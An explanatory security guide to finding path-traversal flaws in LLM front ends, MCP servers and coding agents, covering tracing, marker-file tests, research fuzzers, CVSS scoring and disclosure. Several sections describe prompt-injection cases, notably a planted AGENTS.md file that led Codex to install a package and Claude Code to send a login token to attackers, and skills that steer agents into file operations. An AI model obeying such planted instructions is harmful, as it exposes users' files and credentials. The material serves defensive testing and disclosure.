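Developers can also look for file-handling flaws before anyone reports them. They can start by listing every feature through which a name or path reaches the disk, then trace each name or path from where it enters the program to the file operation that uses it, and finally test their own installation with a harmless file. Automated tools can do part of this work, but one of the best-known tools for testing agents can't detect path traversal.

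### List every route to the disk

The list should include every feature that uses a value from outside the program in a file path. People remember the upload button but forget features that use files only in passing, such as profile pictures.

| Feature | Values that may become part of a path | Easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Attachments | file name, extension | previews, and the cleanup step afterwards |
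| Audio | file name, extension | temporary copies for transcription |
| Knowledge bases | file name, collection name | files that an outside parsing service returns |
| Imported and exported chats | chat title, identifiers inside the imported file | attachments that the chat refers to by path |
| Avatars | picture name or address | other features that use the same field to choose a folder |
| Templates | template name | functions that list files but also create folders |
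| Model files | file name | deletion after the transfer |
| Skills, plugins and other archives | name of every member, target of every link | unpacking that happens only at first use |
| File tools | every argument, including lists and options | helper functions that the model can call by accident |
| Accounts and projects | user identifier, project name | folders named after a value in a request header |

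Most web programs register their addresses in a few places in the source code, and most agents can print a list of the tools they offer the model. Together, these addresses and tools cover most of the routes. The list of addresses should include those the interface no longer uses, since anyone can still send requests to them.

Kennedy recommends recording which MCP servers are running, what permissions each has and what outside data each reads. It also helps to note which servers run together. The flaws in mcp-server-git, for example, became more serious when the model could also write files through a second server.

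A tester who only types prompts into the chat box will miss many of these routes. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) sorts 2,888 published flaws from 230 open-source components. It identifies 41 that an attacker can exploit only through something a model does, and 75 others in software built around models. About two thirds of the 41 involved injected code, commands or database queries. Path traversal was common among the 75, and the paper's example is a flaw in Open WebUI that an attacker can reach with an ordinary web request.

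### Trace each value to the file operation

In security research, a source is a place where outside data enters a program, and a sink is an operation that could do damage with that data. For file-handling flaws, the source is usually a field in a request or an argument of a tool call. The sink is a function that opens, writes, copies, moves, lists or deletes a file. The tester follows the value from source to sink and notes every step that changes or checks it.

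Suppose a front end lets people import chats that they saved elsewhere:

```python
@app.post("/chats/import")
def import_chats(upload: ImportedChats, user=Depends(get_current_user)):
    for chat in upload.chats:
        save_chat(user.id, chat.title, chat.messages)

def save_chat(user_id, title, messages):
    folder = CHAT_DIR / user_id
    path = folder / f"{title}.json"
    path.write_text(json.dumps(messages))
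```

The trace for the title goes like this:

1. `chat.title` comes from the imported file, so whoever wrote that file chose it. That may not be the person importing it.
2. `import_chats` passes the title to `save_chat` unchanged.
3. `save_chat` joins it to the user's folder. If the title is an absolute path, Python's `/` operator for paths discards the folder, as `os.path.join` does.
4. `write_text` creates the file or overwrites an existing one.

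No step checks where the path leads, so this feature probably has the flaw. The `.json` ending limits which existing files an attacker could overwrite, but it doesn't keep a new file inside the folder. The user's identifier also reaches the same file operation, but the sender can't choose it because the server takes it from the login session.

Other features may also call `save_chat`, and a tester needs to trace each one. If the program saves its own chats under random titles, a tester who traced only that feature would consider the function safe.

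Tracing in both directions is worthwhile. Starting from the inputs helps find values that nobody thinks of as paths, such as DB-GPT's user identifier. Starting from the file operations also finds operations on files with hard-coded names, such as OpenClaw's `IDENTITY.md`. Searching for `open` alone isn't enough. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) lists 69 functions in JavaScript and 133 in Python that could be the sink in a path traversal flaw.

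A path can also be hidden inside another value. Sun and colleagues describe a tool that accepted a web address, took out the part that should have been a project number and used it in a file path. The developer had assumed that part would be a number, but the code never checked.

A check between source and sink is effective only if every route to the file operation passes through it, nothing changes the file path afterwards, and a refusal ends the request. The filesystem MCP server had a check in the right place, but its error handler discarded the refusal.

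Code-scanning programs such as CodeQL can automatically follow values through many functions. Sun and colleagues wrote CodeQL rules that treat every argument of an MCP tool as a source and raise an alert if one reaches a sink without passing a recognised safeguard. Recognising a safeguard is easier than judging whether it works. For example, a rule that accepts any path resolution as a safeguard would have missed the flaw in the filesystem server, which resolved the path correctly and then compared it incorrectly.

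Scanners also lose track of values when a program chooses which function to call while it is running. An agent may look up the tool that the model named and call `tool.run()`, and the scanner can't tell which tool's code will run. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that calls like this caused 9 of the 25 misses by LLMSmith, an earlier scanner. A person can work around this by starting a separate trace at each tool's function.

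### Test with a marker file

If a trace shows that a value may reach a file operation unchecked, a test on one's own installation can show whether it does. The test needs a marker, a text file with harmless, unique contents placed outside the allowed folder.

1. Install the same version with the same settings on a separate machine or in a container that holds no real data.
2. Create an allowed folder, such as `/srv/test/files`, and a marker at `/srv/test/marker.txt`. Give the server process permission to read and change the marker. Otherwise the operating system may block the request and make a missing check look like a working one.
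3. Send an ordinary request for a file inside the allowed folder and confirm that it works. If the feature is broken or the login has expired, it will refuse everything.
4. Send the test request, save the response, and compare the files on disk with how they were before.
5. Restore the files before the next test.

Using different text in each marker makes it clear which request caused which result. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, automate this with a tool called TrustProbe. It puts a unique string in the test input and confirms a trace only if the program calls the expected function by the expected route with the string in its arguments. The researchers then separately confirm a visible effect, such as a change to a scratch file.

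In this table, a request "reaches the marker" if the response contains the marker's text, or if the marker changes or disappears.

| Category | What to request | Result that shows a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Parent segments | `../marker.txt`, and `..` alone in any field that chooses a folder | The request reaches the marker or lists the folder above. |
| Absolute path | the marker's full path | The request reaches the marker. |
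| Other separators | the parent-segment test with backslashes | On Windows, the request reaches the marker. |
| Encoded forms | the parent-segment test with dots and slashes percent-encoded, once and then twice | The request reaches the marker, or the response reveals whether it exists. |
| Sibling name | a second marker in `/srv/test/files-old` | The request reaches that marker. |
| Links | a link in the allowed folder that leads to the marker, and another that leads to the marker's folder | A request through either link reaches the marker. |
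| Missing target | a write through a link whose target does not exist yet | A new file appears outside the allowed folder. |
| Archive members | an archive with an ordinary member, a member with `..` in its name, and a link followed by a member whose path goes through it | A file appears outside, either at once or when the program first uses the contents. |
| The folder itself | `.` or an empty name, sent to a delete feature | The allowed folder disappears. |

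Step 4 includes checking the disk because the server's response may not show what happened to the file. A server that strips directories from a name may accept `../marker.txt` and report success, even though it safely stored `marker.txt` in the allowed folder. An error message doesn't prove that the server refused the path, because the program may have emptied the marker before something else failed.

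On Linux, a backslash is an ordinary character in a file name, so the backslash test may leave an oddly named file inside the allowed folder. The file is harmless there, but it could cause problems if the program later copies it to a Windows machine, where a backslash separates folders.

The table doesn't cover file ownership. To test it, the tester uploads a file from one ordinary account, then tries to list, read, change and delete it from another. If the program supports sharing, the tester should repeat the test after giving the second account read-only access to the file.

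These tests are also unlikely to reveal a race between a check and the file operation, because nothing changes the file between the two. Races are easier to find in the source code, by looking for a check on a path followed by an operation that looks up the same path again.

### Call the file tool directly

A browser or a model may change a test value before it reaches the code. Browsers normally remove `..` from a web address before sending the request, so the tester needs a program that sends the address exactly as written.

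Models also alter test values before passing them to a tool. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, the prompt contained a path where the tool expected a project number. The model replaced the path with an ordinary number before calling the tool, so the tool never received the test value. In another test, the model escaped unusual characters until the prompt presented the value as text that it must not change. A tester who stopped after the first attempt would have recorded a pass in both cases.

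It is better to test a file tool by sending a test call from a small MCP client, without a model. If the tool fails, the developer has a flaw to fix, even if today's model would refuse to make that call. A later test through the whole front end can show whether users get a chance to refuse the call and, if so, whether they can read the file path.

That later test should deliver the text the way an attacker would. Wang and colleagues confirmed 104 flaws using text in installed skills, but only 33 still worked when they pasted the same instructions into the chat. Most of the others failed because the agent took a different path through its code or passed different arguments, not because it refused. A program may therefore pass a test in the chat box but fail it when the same text comes from a skill.

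### What a sweep of 19,000 repositories found

In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser of the security company Trend Micro describe a search for flaws in more than 19,000 public MCP server repositories. There was far too much code for people to read, so they used agents to find and filter possible flaws, then checked the remaining reports by hand.

| Stage | Reports left |
|---|---|
| An agent running on Gemini reads the source code | 17,558 |
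| The same model reviews the reports with a more critical prompt | just over 15,000 |
| The researchers draw a random sample | 2,287 |
| An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the sample | 438 |
| People check the reports it kept | 93 |

Of the 438 reports left after the final filter, 93 (21.2%) were confirmed flaws, compared with 93 of 2,287 (4.1%) in the whole sample. Finding one confirmed flaw would have meant reading about five of the filtered reports, or about 25 from the whole sample in random order.

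Most of the mistakes came from ignoring context. In 56.4% of the 438 cases, the agent flagged something that didn't matter in that program, such as a way to change a database that users were already allowed to change. In another 17%, it reported a missing login, which the researchers had told it to ignore. Both rates apply only to these models and prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a current model may do much better.

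Path traversal made up 19% of the confirmed flaws, or about 18 cases. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports a similar share. Of the 53 MCP server flaws it collected, 9 (17%) were path traversal and more than half were command injection, in which an attacker gets the server to run a command. The 19% and 17% are shares of known flaws, so they don't show how many servers have these flaws.

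Oliveira and Fiser did estimate a total for all the repositories, of about 770. They multiplied the rate from their sample by the number of repositories:

93 / 2,287 × 19,000 ≈ 770

The rate is the number of confirmed flaws per report, but 19,000 is a number of repositories. The calculation would work only if there were one report for each repository. The sample came from just over 15,000 reports, so the matching estimate is:

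93 / 2,287 × 15,000 ≈ 610

The article's range for sampling error was 630 to 940 flaws, which becomes roughly 500 to 740 after the same correction. The article also presents 770 flaws as about 4% of repositories, but that doesn't follow, because one repository can have several flaws. The 93 confirmed flaws seem to have come from only 68 repositories.

The article's wider range, 600 to 1,650, allows for real flaws that the final agent rejected. Nobody checked the 1,849 reports the agent discarded, so the researchers assumed that it had kept between 60% and 100% of the real flaws. They could have measured that share by checking a random sample of the discarded reports. Even then, the total would leave out any flaw that the first agent never reported.

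### Why 82% of servers are not known to be vulnerable

Endor Labs' figure of 82%, from *State of Dependency Management 2025* (Plate and Compagna, 2025), is the share of MCP implementations that use risky file operations, as Kennedy words it. Many articles about MCP instead give it as the share of servers that are vulnerable to path traversal.

The count, about 2,140 of 2,614, would include a server with a perfect containment check and one that only opens its own settings file. It shows how many implementations need a trace but doesn't measure how many would fail a marker test.

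Sun and colleagues counted only flaws they could trigger. Their tool, VIPER-MCP, traces the code, writes a prompt that should lead a model to the flaw, runs the server and keeps adjusting the prompt. They scanned 39,884 repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws of three types: path traversal, command injection and forged web requests. That is about 0.3 flaws per 100 repositories across all three types.

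This probably underestimates how common such flaws are. VIPER-MCP can test only servers that it can start, and some depend on outside services that aren't available during a scan. It also relies on a model to write and judge the prompts. When that model was Claude Haiku 4.5, VIPER-MCP triggered flaws in at most 2 of 130 vulnerable servers because the model refused to help.

With a model that refused less often, VIPER-MCP found flaws in 120 of those 130 servers and raised no false alarms on 130 others that experts had judged safe. But VIPER-MCP itself had discovered 67 of the vulnerable servers. If it found all of those again, its ten misses were among the other 63, a miss rate of 16% for those servers, compared with the published 7.7% for all 130. Sun and colleagues attribute the misses to flaw types the tool doesn't yet cover, such as database injection.

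The same study also tested a Cisco scanner that judges a server mainly by its tools' descriptions. The scanner missed 95 of the 130 vulnerable servers and wrongly flagged 32 of the safe ones. A description can show that a tool reads files, but the check that keeps the tool inside its allowed directory is in the code.

### AgentFuzz has no file operations on its list

Fuzzing means running a program on many varied inputs and watching for failures. An ordinary fuzzer changes bytes at random, which rarely produces a sentence that would make a model choose a particular tool. Liu and colleagues built AgentFuzz to write and improve such sentences.

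AgentFuzz starts from a fixed list of dangerous functions. It finds each place where the program calls one, traces backwards to see which functions lead there, and gives their names to a language model. The model guesses from the names what the feature does and writes a prompt that should activate it. AgentFuzz then runs the agent and scores the prompt:

*F* = 0.5*S* + 0.5*D* − *P*

*S* is a model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the functions that ran match the intended ones. *D* is 1 divided by the number of steps remaining to the dangerous call, so it rises as the prompt gets closer. *P* is a penalty that grows each time AgentFuzz reuses a prompt, so that it doesn't keep retrying one that isn't working. AgentFuzz picks the prompt with the highest score and changes either the wording, to activate a different feature, or the data, to satisfy a condition in the code.

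Liu and colleagues ran it on 20 popular open-source agents with web interfaces. It examined 828 dangerous calls and reported 34 flaws in 14 of the agents, and all 34 were real.

None of the 34 flaws was a path traversal flaw, and none could have been, because the list of dangerous functions includes none that read or write files. The list covers running commands, evaluating code, sending web requests, filling in templates and querying databases. One of the 20 programs appears to be ChuanhuChatGPT, where three features had path flaws until September 2024. AgentFuzz reported nothing there, but it could not have detected those flaws even if the tested version still had them. Using it to find file-handling flaws would require adding file operations to the list and a way to detect when a path leaves the allowed folder.

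Liu and colleagues also checked 83 randomly chosen calls that AgentFuzz had not flagged and found one real flaw. At that rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten among all the calls it did not flag, although an estimate based on a single case is very rough. AgentFuzz looks for flaws that a single prompt can trigger, but in the missed case the agent stored text from one message and used it dangerously only after a second. File features often work this way, with an upload in one request and a preview or an export in the next. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) is a fuzzer for flaws that involve several tools in one workflow.

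### AgentLens holds a conversation

*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that tests agents over several messages. The tool first builds a graph of the agent's components and the calls and data that pass between them. It then labels each component with any safeguards, such as a confirmation step, and with possible weaknesses drawn from published vulnerability reports and its own search of the code.

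AgentLens traces routes through the graph from places where outside text can enter to operations that could do harm. For each route, a language model writes a conversation of up to five messages that looks like normal work and includes the test input at a suitable moment. In one test, the agent read a project's README, wrote code based on it, wrote a test for that code and ran the test.

AgentLens produced 70 routes and triggered 44 flaws across five coding agents, taking an average of 40 minutes per agent. Lv and colleagues had people review the results. Twelve of the flaws have published CVE numbers. Two of those are path traversal flaws, one of which let an agent read files outside its workspace, while the other let a patch change such files.

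The 44 problems are of quite different kinds. In two of the published cases, the agent wrote unsafe database code because a project's coding standard contained bad instructions. Some projects would call that a prompt injection rather than a flaw in the program. Readers can therefore infer little about file handling from the total.

No one knows how many flaws the five agents have, so Lv and colleagues used another program to measure how many AgentLens misses. They chose 20 published flaws in one version of OpenClaw, and AgentLens found 15. Claude Opus 4.6, the model it runs on, found at most two without AgentLens. The model may have read about some of these flaws in its training data, but its poor results without AgentLens suggest that this didn't help much. The five-message limit keeps costs down, but it would have to be raised to find flaws that take more messages to set up.

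### TrustProbe looks for flaws that a skill can trigger

Of these tools, TrustProbe has the most published results on files. Wang and colleagues used it to find out what a malicious skill could make an agent do. TrustProbe lists the agent's dangerous operations, including file operations, and traces backwards from each. A language model then writes a believable skill for each trace, containing the unique test string. TrustProbe installs the skill, runs the agent in a fresh session and revises the skill if the string doesn't arrive.

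In 11 open-source agents it traced 1,566 routes. The agents reached the dangerous operation on 1,150 of them, but the test string arrived there on only 104, or 6.6% of all routes. Reaching a file operation is common in normal use, which is why a list of reachable operations greatly overstates the number of flaws. All 104 also produced a visible effect:

| Type of flaw | Number |
|---|---|
| Running a command | 49 |
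| File disclosure | 27 |
| File modification | 22 |
| Sending a web request | 5 |
| Running code | 1 |

Wang and colleagues count a flaw when text from a skill controls an operation that the program hasn't checked and the user hasn't approved, so the 49 file flaws aren't necessarily path traversal. For example, an agent with permission to read any file on the disk can have such a flaw without having an allowed folder to escape from. The researchers also count each route through a faulty function as a separate flaw, though a developer might fix several with one change.

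The main tests ran with permissive settings and nobody to refuse an action. Eight of the agents had approval settings that could apply to 89 of the flaws. Under the strictest settings that allowed an unattended run, 31 of the 89 flaws could still be exploited. In some cases the code never checked the approval settings, and in others the settings didn't cover the operation. A tester should therefore repeat a successful marker test with approvals switched on.

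Wang and colleagues also compared TrustProbe with other tools on the four agents written in Python. LLMSmith made 5 correct reports and 328 false ones, while AgentFuzz found nothing in 57 hours. TrustProbe scored 100%, but the comparison used only the 20 flaws that TrustProbe had already found, so it can't show whether TrustProbe missed any.

AgentFuzz, VIPER-MCP and TrustProbe all depend on a model to pass the test value to the dangerous operation. None of them would send Open WebUI an attachment with `..` in its name, or change the field that selects a chat folder in SillyTavern. They also don't test whether one user can delete another's file, since the path in that request is normal. To test those features, a tester still needs the list of routes, a program that can send web requests, and a second account.

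## Judging how serious a flaw is

A marker test can prove that a flaw exists, but the people fixing it also need to know how urgent it is. Severity depends mainly on who can reach the feature, whether they need a login, whether the flaw lets them read, write or delete files, and which files the server process can access.

Anyone who could reach the server could exploit either ChatDev's upload flaw or SillyTavern's preview flaw. The ChatDev flaw is much worse because it let a stranger write and delete files, while the SillyTavern flaw only revealed whether a file existed. A login requirement helps only if accounts are hard to get. The server process's permissions limit the damage, but even a process in a container can usually reach the conversations and keys an attacker probably wanted.

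A flaw that only lets an attacker read files can be as serious as one that lets them write files. Langflow, a visual tool for building applications on language models, lets users run Python code as a workflow step. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-378*, an attacker who reads the secret that signs Langflow's logins can forge a login for any user and then run code this way. Deleting files gives an attacker less control, but it can do more than destroy data. For example, if a program treats a missing account database as a new installation, the next visitor may be able to create the administrator's account.

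### How a written file becomes running code

To run code by writing a file, an attacker needs another program that will later run the file, load it or trust its contents. Most computers have many such programs.

| File that an attacker writes | How it takes effect |
|---|---|
| Part of the front end's own code, or a library it uses | The server usually runs it after the next restart. |
| A startup script or scheduled task | The operating system runs it at login or at a set time. |
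| A pickled model | Code inside it runs when a program loads the model. |
| A settings file that names a command | A program runs the command when it next needs it. |
| A list of accepted keys, such as SSH's `authorized_keys` | The login service lets the attacker in. |

The attacker has to know or guess the file's path, which is often easy, and the server process needs permission to write there. The contents must also be valid input for the program that reads them, which the attacker can ensure when an upload feature saves the attacker's bytes unchanged.

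The attacker's code runs with the permissions of the program that uses the file, and these may be greater than the server's own. If the server can write to a script that root runs every night, the attacker gets root access. But the attacker loses the most direct way to run code if the server can't change its own program files.

### When plain text is enough

A flaw that only lets an attacker write text files can still be serious, because coding agents read the instruction files developers leave in a project's folder, such as `AGENTS.md`, and generally follow them. If the agent can run commands, plain-English instructions in such a file can have the same effect as a script.

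A website can save a file to the Downloads folder without the user's approval. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* describes an attempted attack. Gal Weizman and Omer Samet of Forever Security investigated an `AGENTS.md` file that had turned up on a customer's computer. It looked like routine engineering guidelines, but it was meant to make OpenAI's coding agent Codex install a malicious package. Forever's software stopped the attempt.

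The researchers then tested the attack, mostly with a harmless package that opened a calculator. They also wrote a different file for Anthropic's Claude Code, which they found much harder to fool.

| Agent | What the planted file achieved | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | The agent installed the package. | more than 90% |
| Claude Code | The agent redirected its requests, including the user's login token, to the researchers' server. | about 50% |
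| Claude Code | The researchers ran code within the same session. | about 20% |

Help Net Security doesn't report the number of attempts, so the precision of these rates is unclear. Codex follows the file only in a trusted folder, but Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there. Codex also changed settings that apply to the whole computer, so later sessions in other projects ran the attacker's command too.

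The file went to the folder where browsers put downloads, so no path traversal took place. Weizman and Samet argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that obeys the instruction file in its folder is working as intended. That seems a little generous, because an agent can at least ask before changing its own settings, as Claude Code normally did for the change in these tests.

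NVIDIA's red team also used a malicious dependency to steer Codex through `AGENTS.md`, though an attacker who controls a dependency can already run some code. The Downloads case means that a restriction to `.md` or `.txt` files is a poor reason to score a path traversal flaw low if an agent works on the same machine.

### Three scores for one Open WebUI flaw

Open WebUI's attachment flaw, which let a user's file name point outside the upload folder, has published CVSS scores of 8.8, 7.5 and 7.3 across two CVE records. GCVE's *CVE-2024-6707* (2024) lists the 8.8 from NIST, the US standards agency that runs the NVD database, and the 7.5 from the cybersecurity agency CISA. The 7.3 in OSV's entry comes from the other record, which GitHub issued.

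All three use version 3.1 of CVSS. FIRST, the non-profit that manages the system, defines eight base metrics, and a scorer picks a value for each:

| Metric | NIST (8.8) | CISA (7.5) | GitHub record (7.3) | What the advisory supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | network | network | network | network |
| Attack complexity | low | low | low | low |
| Privileges required | low | **none** | **none** | low |
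| User interaction | none | none | none | none |
| Scope | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Confidentiality | high | high | **low** | high, if the write leads to running code |
| Integrity | high | **none** | **low** | high |
| Availability | high | **none** | **low** | high |

The values in bold conflict with the advisory. When the scope is unchanged, the score comes from two sums:

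*Exploitability* = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

*Impact* = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)]

Each letter stands for a number attached to the chosen value. For the three impacts, high is 0.56, low is 0.22 and none is 0. For privileges, none is 0.85 and low is 0.62. The other three values are the same in all the vectors: 0.85 for a network attack, 0.77 for low complexity and 0.85 for no user interaction. The calculator adds the two results, caps the total at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place:

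| Vector | Exploitability | Impact | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 2.84 | 5.87 | 8.71 | 8.8 |
| CISA | 3.89 | 3.60 | 7.48 | 7.5 |
| GitHub record | 3.89 | 3.37 | 7.26 | 7.3 |

NIST correctly rates the privileges required as "low", and the other two vectors are wrong. The handler printed in KoreLogic's *KL-001-2024-006* (2024) identifies the logged-in user before it runs, and the demonstration sends a login token. FIRST defines "low" as basic user capabilities, which describes an ordinary chat account.

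The best argument for "none" comes from the newer CVSS wording in CERT/CC's *Privileges Required*, under which accounts that people can create for themselves generally don't count as a requirement if the attacker can get one as part of the attack. That would be a fair reading on a server with open registration. But with the correct impacts it would raise the score to 9.8, so it doesn't justify either of the lower scores.

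**Integrity.** CISA's vector for the Open WebUI flaw lists no effect on integrity, even though the flaw's whole effect is to write files. The vector would suit a flaw that only discloses files. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) gives the same vector, and the same score of 7.5, to a web server flaw that reveals an administrator's password. Whoever scored the Open WebUI flaw may have seen "path traversal" and assumed that it read files. CISA's separate triage entry rates the flaw's technical impact as "total", which is hard to reconcile with the vector.

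The "low" rating in the GitHub record doesn't fit either. FIRST reserves it for cases where the attacker can't control the consequences of a change, or can change only a limited amount. Here the attacker chose what to write and could put it anywhere the server process had write access.

FIRST uses the **availability** metric for the service itself, not its data. Deleting a website's pages affects only integrity, because the server keeps running and serves the wrong content. But an attacker who overwrites Open WebUI's database or program files can stop it from working, so a rating of "high" is reasonable.

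The **confidentiality** value is the least certain, because the upload doesn't return anyone's files. A rating of "High" assumes the attacker goes on to run code or log in. FIRST tells scorers to stop at an outcome they are confident an attacker can achieve, and KoreLogic demonstrated the upload only with a harmless text file. But KoreLogic also named two ways an attacker could continue, and FIRST tells scorers to assume any reasonable configuration that an attack needs. A scorer who rejected both routes would record no effect on confidentiality and get a score of 8.1.

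NIST's score of 8.8 therefore fits best. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU95618 Path traversal in Open WebUI* (2024), which uses CVSS 4.0, also rates the privileges required as low and the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability as high.

The errors in the two lower scores partly cancel out, so the scores look closer to the right answer than they are. Leaving out the login requirement raises the score by about a point, but understating the damage lowers it by more. Correcting only the login requirement in the GitHub record's vector would lower its score to 6.3, which is "medium" in CVSS. All three published scores are in the "high" band, so a reader who sees only that label won't notice that they differ.

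Scope can cause similar confusion. It records whether a flaw affects something that a different security authority controls, as when a program escapes from a virtual machine to the host. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-79* (2026) gives a score of 9.9 to a file-write flaw in Langflow's upload feature, while Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5027* (2026) gives 8.8 to a write through the same web address. The two vectors differ only in scope, so it helps to compare vectors before comparing scores.

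Flaws in file tools are harder to score. FIRST's guide treats a malicious document as a local attack that needs a user to open it, even if the document arrived over the internet. If Anna asks her assistant to read a planted document, and a flaw in the file tool then exposes and changes her files, the flaw scores at most 7.8. If the agent picks up new documents on its own, the same flaw needs no action from Anna, and the maximum score rises to 8.4.

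### What a CVSS score leaves out

FIRST says that CVSS measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. Most published scores are base scores, which are meant to stay the same over time and across installations. CVSS has further metrics for the availability of attack code and for local conditions, but operators have to fill in the local ones. It does not cover exposure or threat.

Suppose two companies run the same affected version of Open WebUI. One keeps it on an internal network for five colleagues and uses only local models. The other has put it on the internet, with open registration and a cloud key that can start new servers. The flaw's severity score is 8.8 for both, but the second company should update immediately.

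The credentials stored in this kind of software make its flaws much more serious. Langflow's workflows contain model-provider keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, which attackers can use or sell immediately (Forkast, 2026). Forkast also quotes the researcher Clark, who argues that a flaw rated 9.9 for severity matters less in practice, if it requires authorisation and a particular kind of target, than one rated 9.3 that anyone can try to exploit over the internet.

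In June 2026 the US government adopted a way of setting priorities that doesn't rely on CVSS scores. A directive from CISA (2026) tells federal agencies to rank updates by four factors. Inside Privacy puts them as questions:

- Is the affected system publicly exposed?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step?
- Does the attacker gain partial or total control?

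Other organisations can use the same questions. The weakness of the second is that the catalogue can lag behind real attacks, as two file-handling flaws in Langflow show.

### Confirmed attacks on Langflow and Flowise

There is public evidence that attackers exploited file-handling flaws in two LLM front ends in 2025 and 2026. Both are visual builders that people also use to run chat applications.

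Langflow's upload feature (CVE-2026-5027) took the file name from the request without cleaning it, as Open WebUI's did. The published score is 8.8, with the same vector that NIST gave Open WebUI's flaw. But Langflow logs visitors in automatically by default, so an anonymous visitor could get a valid session with one request, as Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck pointed out in a LinkedIn post quoted by The Hacker News (2026). The flaw would score 9.8 under that default setting.

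As of June 2026, the known attacks seemed only to have written test files. In *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity (2026) later described a much more serious one. VulnCheck had put a real, vulnerable copy of Langflow online on 12 May to see who would attack it. An attacker used the upload flaw to run code and had an interactive session by 20 May. They installed remote-access software and a scheduled task, and on 30 May ran a program that collected credentials and sent them out. Reiter et al. don't say which file the attacker wrote to get the code running.

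Reiter and colleagues also counted more than 15,000 successful attempts on their Langflow decoys. That total covers three flaws, only one of which is path traversal, and counts attempts, not victims. Censys, which scans the internet, found about 7,000 exposed copies of Langflow, according to The Hacker News. VulnCheck later counted hundreds of copies that were exposed and still vulnerable. Tenable's *TRA-2026-26* gives 1.9.0 as the fixed version.

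VulnCheck added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 8 June, and added a second Langflow path traversal flaw, CVE-2026-33497, on 11 August. Its table shows neither in CISA's catalogue, so an operator who relied only on that catalogue would have had no reason to treat either flaw as urgent.

The other product, Flowise, had a flaw in its chat attachment feature. OSV's *CVE-2025-71333* explains that Flowise built a path from the chat and workflow identifiers in the request, so anyone could write files elsewhere on the server without logging in. This applied when Flowise stored uploads on its own disk, which was the default.

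CIRCL's *CVE-2025-26319* (2025), an earlier record for what appears to be the same flaw, lists it as exploited from June 2025, with the status "confirmed". CrowdSec's *FlowiseAI* (2025), which draws on attack reports from the company's users, counts 106 internet addresses from which attackers tried to exploit it and describes the targeting as selective. According to BeyondMachines' *Flowise low coding platform vulnerable to pre-authentication arbitrary file upload*, the researchers who found the flaw decided to publish because they had already seen attacks. Version 2.2.7-patch.1 fixes the flaw.

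Public records include a demonstration of Open WebUI's attachment flaw but no confirmed attack. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-6707* (2024) lists the flaw as absent from the catalogue of exploited flaws. EPSS, a statistical model that estimates the chance of a flaw being exploited in the next 30 days, put this one at about 1% in September 2026. This is mildly reassuring, but an attack could go unnoticed. VulnCheck saw the Langflow intrusion because it was monitoring a copy it had set up for that purpose, while a similar attack on a private chat server might leave only one changed file as a trace.

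## Reporting a flaw and publishing it

Once a tester has confirmed a flaw, the developers need to know about it before an attacker finds it. Under the usual arrangement, called coordinated disclosure, the tester reports the flaw privately, and neither side publishes the details until the developers have released a fix. This depends mostly on goodwill, because the developers may never answer and the tester can publish at any time.

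### Finding the contact and writing the report

Many projects name a security contact in a file called `SECURITY.md`. The whole policy is worth reading, because some are strict. Open WebUI accepts reports only through GitHub's private form and closes any that arrive by email or through a bounty platform (*Security Policy*, 2026).

If a project lists no contact, GitHub's *Coordinated disclosure of security vulnerabilities* suggests opening a public issue that asks for one. Anyone can read that issue, so it shouldn't contain any information about the flaw. Even a title like "problem with chat import" would show an attacker where to look.

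A good report lets a maintainer confirm the flaw without asking questions. Take the chat import feature from the tracing example, where a title in an imported file could lead outside the user's folder. With invented version numbers, the report might contain:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Summary | A logged-in user can create files outside the chats folder by importing a chat. |
| Affected versions | Tested on 2.3.1 with default settings. The same line appears in every release since 2.1.0. |
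| Cause | `save_chat` joins the imported title to the user's folder and never checks where the path leads. |
| Demonstration | Steps that create a harmless marker file on a test installation, with the expected and actual results |
| Impact | The attacker needs an ordinary account and can write wherever the server process can, but only files ending in `.json`. |
| Suggested patch | Save each chat under an identifier that the server generates. |

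People often leave out the range of affected versions, so someone else has to reconstruct it from the project's history. *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026) describes GitHub's staff doing this for many advisories. A suggested patch is optional, but it can save a small project a lot of time.

The finder should also say when they intend to publish. Many researchers allow 90 days. GitHub considers it acceptable to publish if the maintainers don't respond or ask for too long a delay, but doesn't define "too long". OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws the company finds in other people's software, normally requires the maintainer's consent before publication.

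Some projects reject deadlines altogether. Open WebUI publishes on its own schedule, tells finders to expect a report to take several weeks to handle, and permanently bans anyone who discloses details before its advisory appears. The rule also covers asking another organisation for a CVE number. A finder whose report goes unanswered must either keep waiting or disclose the flaw and lose the chance to report anything to the project again.

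### Private reporting on GitHub

Most of the front ends and file tools discussed so far have their code on GitHub. If a project has switched on private reporting, its "Security and quality" tab has a button for reporting a vulnerability. GitHub's *Privately reporting a security vulnerability* describes the form, which by default asks for a summary, details, a demonstration and the impact.

Submitting the form creates a proposed advisory that the finder and the maintainers can discuss privately. GitHub automatically lists the finder for credit. The maintainers can accept the report as a draft advisory, ask questions or close it. Either side can start a temporary private fork, a hidden copy of the code where they can work on the fix together. An ordinary pull request would show the flaw to everyone before users had a fixed version.

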